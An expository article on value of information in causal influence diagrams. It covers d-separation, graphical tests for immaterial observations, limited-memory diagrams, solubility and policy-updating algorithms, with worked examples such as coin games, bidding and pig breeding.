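# When observations and remembered decisions matter in causal influence diagrams

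## What it means for an observation to matter to a decision

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes are variables that represent chance events, an agent's decisions, and an outcome, which is a number the agent wants to be as high as possible. Arrows run from cause to effect, and no chain of arrows leads back to where it began. By convention, circles represent chance events, squares represent decisions and a diamond represents the outcome. Influence diagrams come from decision analysis, a field that aims to help people choose better. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) used them to predict what a machine learning system will do when its developers train it to maximise an objective.

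In a causal influence diagram, an arrow from a coin to a prize means that the coin affects the prize, while an arrow from a coin to a decision means that the agent knows how the coin landed when it chooses. The agent decides how to use that knowledge. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the discovery of Neptune. Astronomers had worked out where the planet should be from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but they did not see it until Johann Galle pointed a telescope at it in September 1846. In the diagram, the telescope adds one arrow from Neptune to Galle's decision. A decision's observations are the variables with arrows into it. The agent cannot see anything else at that moment, though it may be able to guess well, as the astronomers did.

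### Calling a coin

Carey, Lee and Evans (2024) use a small game as an example in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*. Someone tosses a fair coin, Z. The agent sees the result and names a side, D. The outcome Y is 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. The diagram has an arrow Z → D because the agent sees the coin, and arrows Z → Y and D → Y because the outcome depends on both the coin and the side the agent names.

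A model consists of the diagram, the possible values of its variables, and a probability distribution for each chance event and for the outcome. Each distribution may depend only on the variables with an arrow into the variable it describes. The model specifies that the coin is fair and the prize is 1, which the diagram alone does not. Infinitely many models fit the same three arrows. For example, the coin could be biased, a hundred-sided die could replace it, or the prize could go to whoever names the wrong side.

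Decisions have no distribution until the agent supplies one through a policy. A policy has one rule for each decision, which gives the choice for every combination of that decision's observations. The coin game has four deterministic rules. Copying the coin has an expected outcome of 1, naming the opposite side has 0, and always saying heads or always saying tails has 0.5. Choosing at random among these four cannot beat the best of them, because the expected outcome is then an average of theirs. The best attainable expected outcome, often called "maximum expected utility", is therefore 1.

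Now cover the coin. Without the arrow Z → D the agent has only two fixed choices left, heads or tails, and each earns 0.5. The value of information of Z for D is the difference:

*best expected Y with the arrow Z → D, minus best expected Y without it* = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

An observation is material if its value of information is strictly positive, and immaterial otherwise. Shachter (2016), in *Decisions and Dependence in Influence Diagrams*, describes a variable as material if seeing it before a decision affects the choice and thereby improves it. The value of information is never negative, because an agent can always ignore what it sees (artint.info, *12.4 The Value of Information and Control*). The same textbook page gives the example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella. The best policy is worth 77 in the original problem and 91 if the person knows the actual weather, so knowing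 the weather is worth 14, and a better forecast can be worth no more than that.

Questions about materiality do not need causal arrows, as Everitt and colleagues note, and results about it also hold for ordinary influence diagrams. Questions about interventions do need causal arrows, as an example in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) illustrates. In the example, a sprinkler and healthy grass each make the other more probable. An arrow in either direction fits those probabilities equally well, but only the arrow from sprinkler to grass correctly implies that laying healthy turf has no effect on the sprinkler.

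### When no model can make the coin matter

If we delete the arrow from Z to Y, the agent still sees the coin, but the outcome now depends only on what the agent does. For example, a contestant might watch a coin land and then open one of two boxes whose contents don't depend on the coin.

Write q(d) for the expected outcome when the agent chooses d. Since the only arrow into Y comes from D, q(d) is the same number after heads as after tails. Take any policy, and say it chooses d₁ after heads and d₂ after tails. Its expected outcome is

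P(heads) · q(d₁) + P(tails) · q(d₂),

which is an average of two numbers, and neither of them exceeds the largest value that q takes. An agent that makes the single best choice every time, with its eyes shut, therefore does at least as well. The coin's value of information is zero.

The argument does not depend on the fairness of the coin, the size of the prize or the number of choices, and it still holds if Z has a thousand possible values. It applies to every model that fits the graph. The proof guarantees that some optimal policy ignores Z, though other optimal policies may respond to it. For example, if the two boxes are equally good, opening the left one after heads and the right one after tails is also optimal.

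A graphical criterion is a test of this sort that uses only the graph. It either rules out materiality in *every* model that fits the graph or leaves it possible. If the test is as strong as it can be, "possible" means that the observation is material in *some* model that fits the graph. Ruling materiality out requires an argument that covers all these models, while a single example, however contrived, is enough to show that it is possible. In the original coin game, with Z → Y in place, the observation is material when the coin is fair. A coin with two heads fits the same graph, but the value of information is then zero.

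The graph can show that an observation may matter, but not how likely it is to matter or how much. If the coin lands heads 999 times in 1,000, an agent that cannot see it will say heads and earn 0.999 on average, so seeing the coin is worth 0.001. If the prize were a million times larger, seeing the coin would be worth 1,000, but the graph would be the same.

A test that uses only the graph is useful because often nobody has the numbers. Ruling out an observation also shrinks the search for a good policy. For example, a yes-or-no decision with five yes-or-no observations has about 4.3 billion fixed rules, while one with four observations has 65,536. The test also identifies information that an optimal agent can ignore, which can be useful to know when that information is a job applicant's gender or a human's instruction to the agent.

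### Reading independence from a graph

The proof for the deleted arrow relied on the fact that Z gives no further information about Y once D is known. We can establish such facts using d-separation, a rule for determining from a graph which variables must be independent once others are known. To apply it, we trace a path between two variables along the arrows, ignoring their direction. Each variable between the two ends of the path is in the middle of a chain, a fork or a collider.

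In the chain Z → W → Y, knowing W blocks the path from Z to Y. Suppose a referee looks at the coin Z and writes down a result W, sometimes wrongly, and the prize Y depends on what the referee wrote. The coin is a good guide to the prize until you read the note, after which it adds no information, because it affects the prize only through the note.

In a fork, Z ← W → Y, the middle variable is a common cause of the other two. For example, the weather W affects both a barometer's reading Z and whether a ferry is delayed, Y. A falling barometer makes a delay more likely, although it does not cause the delay. Someone who already knows the weather learns nothing more about the ferry from the barometer, so here too knowing W blocks the path.

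Colliders work the other way round. Let Z and U be two fair coins, and let a lamp W light up when they match, so that Z → W ← U. The coins are independent, and the path between them is blocked until someone observes the lamp. Once someone sees it lit, heads on one coin means heads on the other, so the path is active. Seeing a consequence of the lamp, such as a neighbour complaining about the light, also activates the path. Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice's *d-Separation Without Tears* (2000) has the more familiar version, usually called "explaining away", in which an effect has two possible causes and finding one of them makes the other less likely.

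Because of colliders, one cannot judge an observation on its own. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for naming U, the coin it cannot see. If it sees only Z or only the lamp, its expected reward is at best 0.5, the same as with no observation at all. If it sees both, it can work out U and get the full reward of 1. So Z adds 0.5 only if the agent also sees the lamp. One observation can also make another unnecessary. If an agent has two exact readings of the same coin, either one is immaterial because the agent can use the other, but losing both lowers its expected reward by 0.5.

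The general rule puts these pieces together. Let S be the set of variables whose values are known. S blocks a path if either of these holds somewhere along it:

- the path has a chain or fork whose middle variable is in S;
- the path has a collider, and S contains neither the collider nor anything downstream of it.

One such place is enough to block the path. A path that S does not block is active, and S d-separates two variables if it blocks every path between them.

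In the coin game without Z → Y, the only path from the coin to the outcome is the chain Z → D → Y, and D blocks it. Restoring the arrow Z → Y adds a second path, which nothing can block because it has no middle variable.

A large graph can have a huge number of paths, but d-separation can be checked without listing them. Geiger, Verma and Pearl (2013), in *d-Separation*, give an algorithm that finds every variable d-separated from a given one in time proportional to the number of arrows. They also wanted to help analysts, who have to get a decision model's probabilities from an expert, avoid spending time on numbers that cannot affect the answer.

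### Sound and complete

Geiger and colleagues state two properties of d-separation, soundness and completeness, and the ideas behind them also apply to tests for materiality. Soundness means that if S d-separates two variables, they are independent given S in every model that fits the graph. Completeness means that d-separation finds every independence that holds in all those models. If S does not d-separate two variables, they are dependent given S in at least one model, so no other method that uses only the graph could identify more independences. *Strong Completeness and Faithfulness in Bayesian Networks* (2013) shows that completeness still holds when every variable has finitely many values, the usual setting for influence diagrams.

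A criterion for materiality is sound if it rules out an observation only when that observation is immaterial in every model that fits the graph. It is complete if it rules out every such observation. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, because a criterion that rules out nothing is sound and one that rules out everything is complete.

Carey, Lee and Evans give a simple criterion: if no directed path leads from D to Y, all observations of D are immaterial. The criterion is sound, since an agent that cannot affect the outcome has no use for information about it. It is not complete, because it misses some immaterial observations. In Z → D → Y, the agent does affect the outcome, so the criterion does not classify Z as immaterial, even though observing Z has no value in any model. A better test would take into account that D blocks the path from Z to Y.

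An active path between an observation and the outcome means that the observation may be informative about the outcome, but that alone does not give the agent a reason to choose differently. Everitt and colleagues therefore warn that the completeness of d-separation does not imply that such an observation is material in some model. For example, let the coin Z and the decision D each be 0 or 1, and let Y = D + Z. Observing the coin gives the agent a great deal of information about Y, but the best choice is D = 1 either way, so the value of information is zero.

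According to a result that Carey cites, variables joined by an active path are dependent in almost all models, so they are independent only by numerical coincidence. But an observation can be immaterial without such a coincidence. If all the numbers in the last example change slightly, D = 1 is still the best choice whatever the coin shows. A completeness proof for materiality therefore has to build, for each graph that the test does not rule out, a model in which the observation changes what the agent should do and the agent gains by it.

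### Drawing memory

So far the agent has made one decision. Suppose it makes two, first D and then D′, and sees the coin at D. At D′ it may or may not remember how the coin landed and what it chose. Since an arrow into a decision stands for access to information, the diagram can represent each memory separately. An arrow Z → D′ means that the agent still has the coin's result, and an arrow D → D′ means that it remembers its earlier choice. If either arrow is missing, the agent has forgotten that item, in the sense that its rule at D′ cannot take it as an input. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) follows this convention and treats memories like any other information the agent might or might not have.

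A remembered decision is one more observation, so its value is also the best expected outcome with the arrow D → D′ minus the best without it. Forgetting complicates the search for a best policy, and much of the theory applies only to "soluble" diagrams, where the agent can choose well at each decision without knowing which rules it followed earlier.

The older convention is no forgetting, under which every decision can use all earlier decisions and everything the agent observed at them. The value of an observation made before one decision therefore includes its value for later decisions. artint.info has an example in which an agent may get a report that people are leaving a building, decides whether to check for smoke, and then decides whether to call the fire department. A fire alarm may have sent the people out, and someone may have tampered with the alarm. Knowing about the tampering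 is worth 1.3 if the agent learns of it just before deciding whether to call. If the agent learns of it before deciding whether to check for smoke, it is worth 1.7, but this is the combined value of two arrows, because the agent will still know about the tampering when it decides whether to call. If the arrow into the later decision is already there, adding the arrow into the earlier one is worth another 0.4.

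## 1966 to 1999: pricing information for an agent that forgets nothing

In August 1966, Ronald Howard of Stanford University published "Information Value Theory", a short paper on what it is worth to know something before deciding. It was reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). Claude Shannon's information theory already provided a measure of the information in a message, but that measure depends only on probabilities. Howard pointed out that if losing everything on the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally probable, news of either carries the same amount of information by Shannon's measure. To work out what the news is worth, one also has to consider the consequences.

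Howard's example is a company bidding for a contract. The company's cost of doing the work, Z, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid, U, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. The two are independent. If the company bids d and d is below U, it wins the contract and makes a profit Y of d − Z. Otherwise Y is 0. A company that knows neither number wins with probability 1 − d/2 and pays 1/2 on average, so its expected profit is

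(1 − d/2) · (d − 1/2).

This is largest at d = 5/4, where it equals 27/96, or about 0.28.

If the company learns its cost before it bids, its best bid is 1 + Z/2. This earns (1 − Z/2)²/2 on average for a given cost and 28/96 averaged over all costs, so knowing the cost is worth 1/96. If the company learns the lowest rival bid instead, it should bid just below U when U is above 1/2, the company's average cost, and otherwise stay out. That earns 54/96 on average, so knowing the rival bid is worth 27/96. A company that knows both numbers bids just below U when U is above Z, and earns 56/96 on average. Knowing both is worth 29/96, slightly more than the sum of their separate values, even though the two numbers are independent.

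Knowing the rival bid is worth 27 times as much as knowing the cost, although the bid's range is only twice as wide. Howard explains that a company that knows the rival bid can control whether it gets the contract, whereas knowing the cost only helps it avoid unprofitable work. A causal influence diagram of the problem doesn't show this difference in value, since Z and U each have a single arrow, into Y.

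### From trees to graphs

Howard's 1966 paper has no influence diagrams. Analysts at the time usually drew decision trees, which branch at every chance event and choice in the order the decision-maker meets them. This order often makes the probabilities awkward to estimate. If a test result arrives before a decision, the analyst needs the probability of each result and the probability of the underlying condition given that result. An expert usually finds it easier to say how common the condition is and how often the test detects it.

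In a 1981 paper reprinted in the same collection, Howard and James Matheson proposed influence diagrams as a remedy. The analyst draws the arrows in whatever order suits the expert and can reverse them later with Bayes' rule if the calculation requires it. An arrow between two chance events therefore need not represent a cause. They also separated three levels of description: which variables depend on which, what form the dependence takes, and the numbers. Graphical criteria use only the first level. An executive might work at that level, knowing that sales depend on price and leaving the rest to others.

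With influence diagrams, analysts could price information by adding an arrow. Howard and Matheson illustrate this with a regulator who must ban, restrict or permit a chemical that may cause cancer. Without further information, the best choice is to restrict it, at an expected cost of $2.2 million. Adding an arrow from the chemical's carcinogenic activity to the decision means the regulator knows the activity before choosing. The best policy is then to permit an inactive chemical, restrict a moderately active one and ban a very active one. This lowers the expected cost to $1.1 million, so knowing the activity is worth $1.1 million. Knowing how much of the chemical people are exposed to is worth $0.4 million. The two facts together are worth less than the sum of their separate values, the opposite of the bidding problem. A laboratory test that sometimes gives the wrong result is worth $0.24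 million.

Howard and Matheson still converted the diagram into a tree to find the best policy. In 1986 Ross Shachter published a method that works directly on the diagram, removing nodes one at a time and reversing arrows where necessary. Dittmer and Jensen describe this method and the faster ones that followed in *Myopic Value of Information in Influence Diagrams*. The standard technique works backwards in time. It averages over whatever the agent never observes, picks the best option for the last decision, averages over what the agent learned just before that decision, picks the best option for the decision before it, and so on.

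The order of averaging and choosing matters. In the coin game, averaging over heads and tails before picking a side gives 0.5, while picking the best side for each outcome and then averaging gives 1. The value of information is the difference between these two values, which is 0.5 here.

### The cost of perfect memory

Howard and Matheson could turn a diagram into a tree only if its decisions came in a definite order, as they do for a single decision-maker, and it met the condition of no forgetting. Every tree meets the second condition because only one history leads to each branching point.

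No forgetting is a natural assumption about a careful person with a good filing system. It also simplifies the backward calculation, because an agent that knows its whole history does not need to know which rules produced it. The price is the size of the rules. Suppose an agent makes ten yes-or-no decisions and receives one new yes-or-no observation before each. By the last decision it has ten observations and nine earlier choices to take into account, which makes

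2¹⁹ = 524,288

possible histories. Its last rule has to give a choice for every one of them, and the number of such rules has more than 157,000 digits. Each further round multiplies the number of histories by four, so with twenty rounds there are about 550 billion.

Much of this history may be useless. If only the latest observation and the previous choice matter for the tenth decision, its rule needs just four entries. One response was to drop the assumption that the agent forgets nothing. Lauritzen and Nilsson did this in 2001 in *Representing and Solving Decision Problems with Limited Information*, using diagrams that show what the agent forgets. In the 1990s, researchers mostly kept the assumption and looked for observations that an optimal agent could ignore.

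### Early tests for useless observations

One of these tests came from Shachter in 1998. *Bayes-Ball* (Shachter, 2013) calls the information needed to solve a problem "requisite" and gives an algorithm that finds it in time proportional to the size of the graph. The algorithm sends an imaginary ball through the diagram, and at each node the rules of d-separation determine whether the ball passes through, bounces back or stops. The agent needs only the observations that the ball reaches. Also in 1998, Enrico Fagiuoli and Marco Zaffalon published a note on redundancy in influence diagrams. According to van Merwijk and colleagues, it identified "structurally redundant" variables under no forgetting.

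*Welldefined Decision Scenarios* (Nielsen and Jensen, 2013; first published in 1999) describes another test, based on the backward calculation. The test is simple enough to do by hand on a game with two decisions.

A referee tosses a coin (Z) in front of the agent. The agent chooses one of two boxes to open (D) and keeps the contents (Y₁), which do not depend on the coin. The referee then writes down how the coin landed, sometimes wrongly, and shows the agent the note (W). The agent then names a side (D′) and wins a prize (Y₂) if that side matches the note. The agent tries to maximize Y₁ + Y₂. Apart from the arrows into the decisions, the diagram has Z → W, D → Y₁, W → Y₂ and D′ → Y₂. Under no forgetting, the agent knows Z when choosing D, and knows Z, D and W when choosing D′. If each variable has two possible values, the agent's rule for D′ covers eight histories.

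The test has four steps:

1. Delete all arrows into decisions.
2. Draw a line between any two variables that have an arrow into the same node.
3. Delete the payoffs and ignore the direction of the remaining arrows.
4. For each decision, keep an observation only if some path connects the two without passing through anything else known at that decision.

After the third step, only two lines remain, one between the coin Z and the note W and one between W and D′. The note is directly connected to D′, so the agent should keep it. The coin is connected to D′ only through the note, which the agent already has, so the agent can forget the coin. No line touches D, so the agent can also forget which box it opened, and it does not need the coin to choose a box. The rule for D′ shrinks from eight entries to two, and the rule for D shrinks from two to one.

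The test is sound, but it misses some useless observations. Suppose we add a lamp whose colour depends on both the box and the note, and the agent sees the lamp before naming a side. The lamp is useless because the agent already has the note. But D and W now both have an arrow into the lamp, so the second step draws a line between them. This creates a path from D through W to Z, and W does not block it, because the agent has not yet seen the note when it opens a box. The test therefore keeps the coin as an observation for D, although the coin still cannot help the agent choose a box.

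Nielsen and Jensen found a similar weakness in Bayes-ball. They give a diagram in which both methods keep an observation that has no bearing on the best choice. They argue that this happens because the expected payoff after a decision can include payoffs that don't affect which option is best. If the prize in the game is larger for heads than for tails, seeing the coin tells the agent how much it can expect to win at the end, but that amount is the same whichever box it opens.

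Their remedy is to first find out which payoffs matter to the decision. They call a payoff relevant to a decision if changing only that payoff can change the decision's best strategy. No change to Y₂ can change which box is best, so Y₂ is not relevant to D. That leaves only Y₁, and the coin gives no information about it.

### The claim of completeness

Nielsen and Jensen said that their algorithm was complete. They wanted completeness because they were working with diagrams that leave the order of some decisions and observations open, and they wanted a program to check whether the missing order mattered. They proved that it does not matter exactly when no observation whose place is open can change the best strategy for a decision by coming just before it. A test that kept too many observations would report ambiguities that did not exist, and the modeller would be asked to settle them.

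In their terminology, an observation is "required" for a decision if the optimal strategy for that decision depends on it in at least one model. This is nearly the same as being material in at least one model. The two notions can differ when strategies tie, because an optimal strategy can then respond to a worthless observation. They agree if "required" instead means that *every* optimal strategy depends on the observation, since an agent without it then does worse.

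Of the earlier work that van Merwijk and colleagues review, only Nielsen and Jensen's paper attempted a completeness result for several decisions. Everitt and colleagues had pointed out two faults in that paper, which van Merwijk and colleagues also report.

According to van Merwijk and colleagues, Nielsen and Jensen's criterion tests whether the observation is d-separated from the relevant payoffs given what the agent knows at the decision. The criterion now in use also conditions on the decision itself. For example, in the diagram Z → D → Y, Z is worthless in every model, but if the test doesn't condition on D, the path from Z to Y is active and the test cannot rule Z out. Either conditioning on D or deleting the arrow Z → D before applying the test fixes this, and the two repairs give the same answer for any observation.

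The other, more serious fault is that the proof assumes an observation has positive value in some model whenever an active path connects it to a relevant payoff. An active path guarantees only that the two are dependent in some model, and the example Y = D + Z showed that dependence is not enough to give the observation positive value.

A small change to Howard's bidding problem shows the gap. Suppose the company has to pay its cost Z whether or not it wins, perhaps because it has already ordered the materials. A bid of d now has an expected profit of

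d · (1 − d/2) − Z.

Profit falls by one unit for every unit of cost, so the cost is very informative about profit. But the best bid is 1 whatever the cost, so knowing the cost is worth nothing. In Howard's original version, it was worth 1/96. Both versions have the same diagram, and in both, profit depends on the cost. A proof that establishes only this dependence could have constructed either version, and the modified one does not show that observing the cost can matter.

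The conclusion may still be true despite the gap in its proof. Filling the gap requires, for each observation the test keeps, a model in which that observation is material. With several decisions, the model must also prevent the agent from compensating at a later decision for what it did not know at an earlier one. Van Merwijk and colleagues constructed such models in 2022 for chance observations in soluble diagrams, which include all diagrams with no forgetting.

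## 2000 to 2001: diagrams that show what is forgotten

Steffen Lauritzen and Dennis Nilsson of Aalborg University used influence diagrams without the no-forgetting assumption, which they called "limited-memory influence diagrams". In these diagrams, the agent remembers an earlier observation or decision only if an arrow runs from it to the later decision. Zhang, Qi and Poole had studied similar diagrams in 1994 under the name "decision networks".

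Lauritzen and Nilsson's main example is a breeder who keeps a pig for four months and then sells it. A healthy pig is worth 1,000 Danish kroner and a pig with a certain disease is worth 300. In each of the first three months a vet tests the pig, and the breeder decides whether to pay 100 kroner for an injection. The test detects the disease in 80% of ill pigs and wrongly reports it in 10% of healthy ones. An injection makes a healthy pig less likely to fall ill and an ill pig more likely to recover.

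A breeder who keeps no records knows only the current month's test result. Each monthly rule then covers two cases, so there are four possible rules for each month and 4³ = 64 policies. The best policy gives no injection in the first month and injects after a positive test in the second and third. It earns 727 kroner on average.

A breeder with full records has 2 possible histories in the first month, 8 in the second and 32 in the third, so there are 2⁴² possible policies, or about 4.4 trillion. The best policy also gives no injection in the first month. It gives one in the second month only after two positive tests in a row, and in the third only after a positive test that month or positive tests in both earlier months. It earns 729 kroner. The records add six arrows to the diagram, together worth about 2 kroner per pig.

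A missing arrow can also mean that two agents cannot communicate. *Solving influence diagrams via efficient mixed-integer programming formulations and heuristics* (Hankimaa, Herrala and colleagues, 2023) describes a group of agents who each read their own imprecise sensor and decide whether to counteract a load that might cause a failure. The outcome is the same for all of them, but they cannot tell each other their readings. The mathematics is the same as for a single agent that forgets each reading before it takes the next.

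### When earlier rules do not matter

Forgetting can make planning circular. If the third test is positive, a breeder without records wants to know how likely the pig is to be ill. That probability depends on whether the pig had injections earlier, which depends on the breeder's rules for the first two months. But the best rules for those months depend on what the breeder will do in the third.

A diagram is soluble if there is a way to order its decisions that avoids this circularity. The formal definition, in the version that van Merwijk and colleagues use, gives every decision an extra parent called a policy node, written Π. A policy node works like a dial that sets which rule the agent follows at that decision. The diagram is soluble if its decisions have an order D₁, …, Dₙ such that, for every i:

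*Dᵢ and its observations d-separate the policy nodes of D₁, …, Dᵢ₋₁ from every outcome that Dᵢ can affect.*

If this holds, the agent can choose well at Dᵢ without knowing how the earlier dials are set. It can therefore choose the rule for the last decision first, then treat that decision as a chance event and work backwards.

In the game with the boxes, the agent sees a coin Z, opens a box D, reads the referee's note W and then names a side D′ to win Y₂. If the only arrows into the decisions are Z → D and W → D′, the agent has forgotten both the coin and the box by the time it names a side.

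Take the order D, D′. Nothing comes before D, so the only condition to check is the one for D′, which can affect only Y₂. Do D′ and W d-separate Π, the policy node of D, from Y₂? The one path between them is

Π → D ← Z → W → Y₂.

The agent knows W, the middle of a chain, so W blocks the path. The collider at D, which the agent has forgotten, would also block the path on its own. The diagram is soluble.

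In the diagram D → Y ← D′, two decisions affect the same outcome, and neither is observed when the other is made. The order D, D′ fails because the path Π → D → Y must be blocked when the agent knows only D′, but it is open. The reverse order fails because Π′ → D′ → Y is open. There are no other orders, so the diagram is insoluble. Adding the arrow D → D′ makes it soluble, because D is then observed when D′ is chosen and blocks every path from Π to Y.

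*Evaluating Influence Diagrams using LIMIDs* (Nilsson and Lauritzen 2013; first published in 2000) proves that a diagram with no forgetting is always soluble. To see why, take any earlier decision D and follow a path from its policy node Π, which must begin Π → D. If the path then follows an arrow out of D, it forms a chain through D, and D blocks it because the agent remembers D. If the path instead goes backwards along an arrow into D, it reaches one of D's observations. That observation cannot be a collider on the path, because its arrow points to D. The agent remembers the observation too, so it blocks the path.

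A diagram can be soluble even when the agent forgets something. In the game with the boxes, the agent forgets two things, but the diagram is still soluble because neither would help the agent name a side.

Lauritzen and Nilsson's own definition in 2001 was slightly stricter. It requires the agent's knowledge at Dᵢ to d-separate the relevant outcomes from the other decisions and all their observations, not only from their policy nodes. Suppose each of two agents sees a fact that matters only for the other's separate payoff. Neither needs to know the other's rule, but the diagram fails the stricter test unless it omits the useless arrows from these facts to the agents' decisions. Parmentier, Cohen and colleagues write in *Integer programming on the junction tree polytope for influence diagrams* (2019) that the 2001 condition is sufficient for finding the optimum one rule at a time, and that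 Koller and Milch generalised it in 2003 to a condition that is also necessary.

### Deleting arrows one at a time

An observation Z of a decision D is nonrequisite if D and its other observations d-separate Z from every outcome that D can affect. The arrow Z → D is then nonrequisite too. Lauritzen and Nilsson use this test repeatedly:

1. For each arrow into a decision, find the outcomes downstream of that decision.
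2. Check whether the decision and its other observations d-separate the arrow's source from those outcomes.
3. If so, delete the arrow.
4. Test the remaining arrows again on the new graph, and stop when none of them is nonrequisite.

The fourth step is needed because one deletion can make another possible. Suppose an agent sees the result Z of a coin toss and then makes two choices, first D and then D′. At D′ it remembers both Z and D. The outcome Y depends only on the two choices. The diagram has the arrows Z → D, Z → D′, D → D′, D → Y and D′ → Y.

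The first arrow to check is Z → D. The agent knows D, but the path Z → D′ → Y avoids D and is active, so the arrow stays for now. The coin could be informative at D because it may help predict what the agent will do at D′.

Next we test the arrow Z → D′. The only other route from the coin to the outcome goes through D, which the agent remembers, so D blocks it. The arrow is therefore nonrequisite, and we can delete it.

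The path Z → D′ → Y no longer exists, so every remaining path from the coin to the outcome goes through D. This makes Z → D nonrequisite as well. Once it is deleted, only D → D′ is left to test, and it stays because D has a direct arrow into Y.

A deletion can also make another arrow removable by reducing the number of outcomes a decision can affect. Nilsson and Lauritzen give an example with four decisions, in which they first delete the arrows from the first and third decisions into the fourth. The third decision then affects only one outcome, and the arrow from the first decision into the third becomes removable. These deletions also save computation, because the calculation has to handle at most four variables together, compared with six under an older method.

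In a soluble diagram, a single pass through the decisions removes every nonrequisite arrow if it works backwards from the last decision. Nilsson and Lauritzen warn that other orders may leave some of these arrows behind. In the coin example, a single pass that starts with D keeps Z → D and then deletes Z → D′. That deletion makes Z → D nonrequisite too, but the pass ends without checking it again.

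The order of deletion does not affect the final graph, as long as the procedure continues until no nonrequisite arrow is left. Lauritzen and Nilsson prove this by showing that a nonrequisite arrow stays nonrequisite when the procedure deletes another one. Two people who delete different arrows first can therefore each delete the other's arrow later and reach the same graph.

The deletion procedure never removes two observations when the agent can give up either one but not both. An agent with two exact readings of a coin is in this position, and the procedure keeps both arrows because the graph does not show that the readings are exact. More generally, suppose that Z is nonrequisite when the agent knows W, and W is nonrequisite when it knows Z. If an active path still led from one of them to the outcome after the agent lost both, we could follow it from the last point where it meets Z or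 W, say W. The rest of the path does not contain Z, so knowing Z could not block it, and W would be requisite, contrary to our assumption.

### Why the deletions cost nothing

Suppose Z is nonrequisite for D and the agent follows any optimal policy. We can reconsider its rule for D while keeping its other rules fixed. Outcomes that D cannot affect have no bearing on the choice. For the outcomes that D can affect, d-separation guarantees that Z adds no information beyond the agent's choice and its other observations. Given the other observations, their expected value under each choice is therefore the same for every value of Z, so the same choice is best whatever the value of Z. The agent can switch to a rule that ignores Z without losing anything. This argument does not require the diagram to be soluble.

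Each deletion leaves the best expected outcome unchanged, so the final graph has the same best expected outcome as the original. Now consider deleting only one of these arrows from the original graph, including one that became removable only after others had gone. The agent then has at most as much information as in the original graph and at least as much as in the final graph. Since the best expected outcome is the same in those two graphs, it must also be the same with only that arrow deleted. Every arrow that the procedure deletes therefore has zero value of information in every model that fits the original graph.

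This proves that the test is sound. In 2022 van Merwijk and colleagues proved that it is also complete for chance observations in soluble diagrams.

### Improving one rule at a time

If an arrow survives the procedure, the observation may be material, and its value depends on the model's probabilities and utilities. That value is the maximum expected utility with the arrow minus the maximum without it. Finding these two maxima is the difficult part of the calculation.

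Lauritzen and Nilsson propose a method called single policy updating. It starts with some rule for every decision. It then takes one decision and keeps the rules for all the others fixed. For each combination of observations at that decision, it finds the choice with the highest expected outcome, and these choices become the new rule. It repeats this step for each decision in turn, never lowering the expected outcome, and stops when a full round brings no improvement.

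For the breeder without records, Lauritzen and Nilsson start with a policy of giving injections at random, which earns 644 kroner on average. Updating the rule for the third month raises the average to 667 kroner, then updating the rule for the second month raises it to 690, and updating the rule for the first raises it to 727. A second round of updates changes nothing. There are only 64 policies, so they could check them all and confirm that 727 is the optimum.

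In a soluble diagram, a single round finds an optimal policy if it starts from random choices and works backwards through the order that makes the diagram soluble. The random start matters. Suppose two decisions, D and D′, each have the options 0 and 1, and the outcome is 2 if both are 1, 1 if both are 0, and 0 otherwise. The diagram is soluble with the arrow D → D′. If D is random at first, the best rule for D′ is to copy D. The best choice at D is then 1, which gives an outcome of 2.

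If the search instead starts with D always at 0, the case D = 1 never occurs, so the rule for D′ can assign any value in that case without affecting the expected outcome. If it assigns 0, switching D to 1 would lower the outcome from 1 to 0, so the search stops with an outcome of 1.

If the arrow is removed, neither decision is made with knowledge of the other, and the diagram is insoluble. Single policy updating gets stuck if it reaches the pair (0, 0), because changing D or D′ alone lowers the outcome from 1 to 0. Reaching the optimum of 2 requires changing both at once, and single policy updating changes only one rule at a time.

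A random start avoids this trap. If D′ is random, D = 1 gives an average utility of 1 and D = 0 gives only 0.5, so the search sets D to 1 and then finds the optimum. But a random start doesn't work in every insoluble diagram. Suppose the combination D = 1, D′ = 0 has a utility of −3 instead of 0. With D′ random, D = 1 then averages −0.5 and D = 0 averages 0.5. If the search updates D first, it sets D to 0, then sets D′ to 0, and gets stuck at a utility of 1.

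When a search gets stuck, the computed value of information can be wrong. Suppose we use the original payoffs to compute the value of letting the agent see D when it chooses D′. The optimum with the arrow from D to D′ is 2, but a search without the arrow that stops at (0, 0) reports 1. The observation therefore appears to be worth 1, but its true value is zero, because planning to choose 1 for both decisions yields 2 without it.

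The computed value can also be too low. Suppose D has an arrow from a coin that has nothing to do with the payoffs. If the search gets stuck at a policy worth 1 in the diagram with this arrow but finds the optimum, worth 2, in the diagram without it, the computed value of the coin is 1 − 2 = −1. The value of information is never negative, so this is clearly a mistake. If the search in the diagram with the arrow starts from the best policy found without it, the computed value can't be negative, but it can still be too high or too low.

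An upper bound on the optimum limits how large the error can be. Lauritzen and Nilsson obtain one for the breeder without records by adding arrows until the diagram is soluble, including arrows from the pig's true health in the previous month, which no breeder could observe. The optimum with these added arrows is 732 kroner. More information cannot lower the optimum, so no policy without records earns more than 732. Even without checking all 64 policies, one would know that the optimum without records is between 727 and 732 and, since the optimum with full records is 729, that the records are worth between 0 and 2 kroner.

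### Exact solutions

The trap has only four policies, so it is easy to check them all. Checking them all is harder for larger insoluble diagrams, even when they look simple. *Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams* (Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon, 2011) describes a game in which players take turns to add a ball to an urn or remove one. Nobody sees the urn or the other players' choices, and the group wins if the urn is empty at the end. The diagram is a chain of urn states with one decision attached to each step.

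Mauá and colleagues prove that, for diagrams of this shape, deciding whether any policy beats a given expected outcome is NP-complete, even if no variable has more than three values. No known method is therefore fast on every large case. If each player can see how many balls are in the urn, the diagram becomes soluble, because the number of balls blocks every path from the earlier policy nodes. The players can then work backwards from the last turn.

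Exact methods can still solve many insoluble problems of moderate size. Mauá and colleagues build policies piece by piece and discard a partial policy if another one is better no matter how the rest of the policy is filled in. They used this method to solve randomly generated problems with up to 150 variables and 10⁶⁴ policies.

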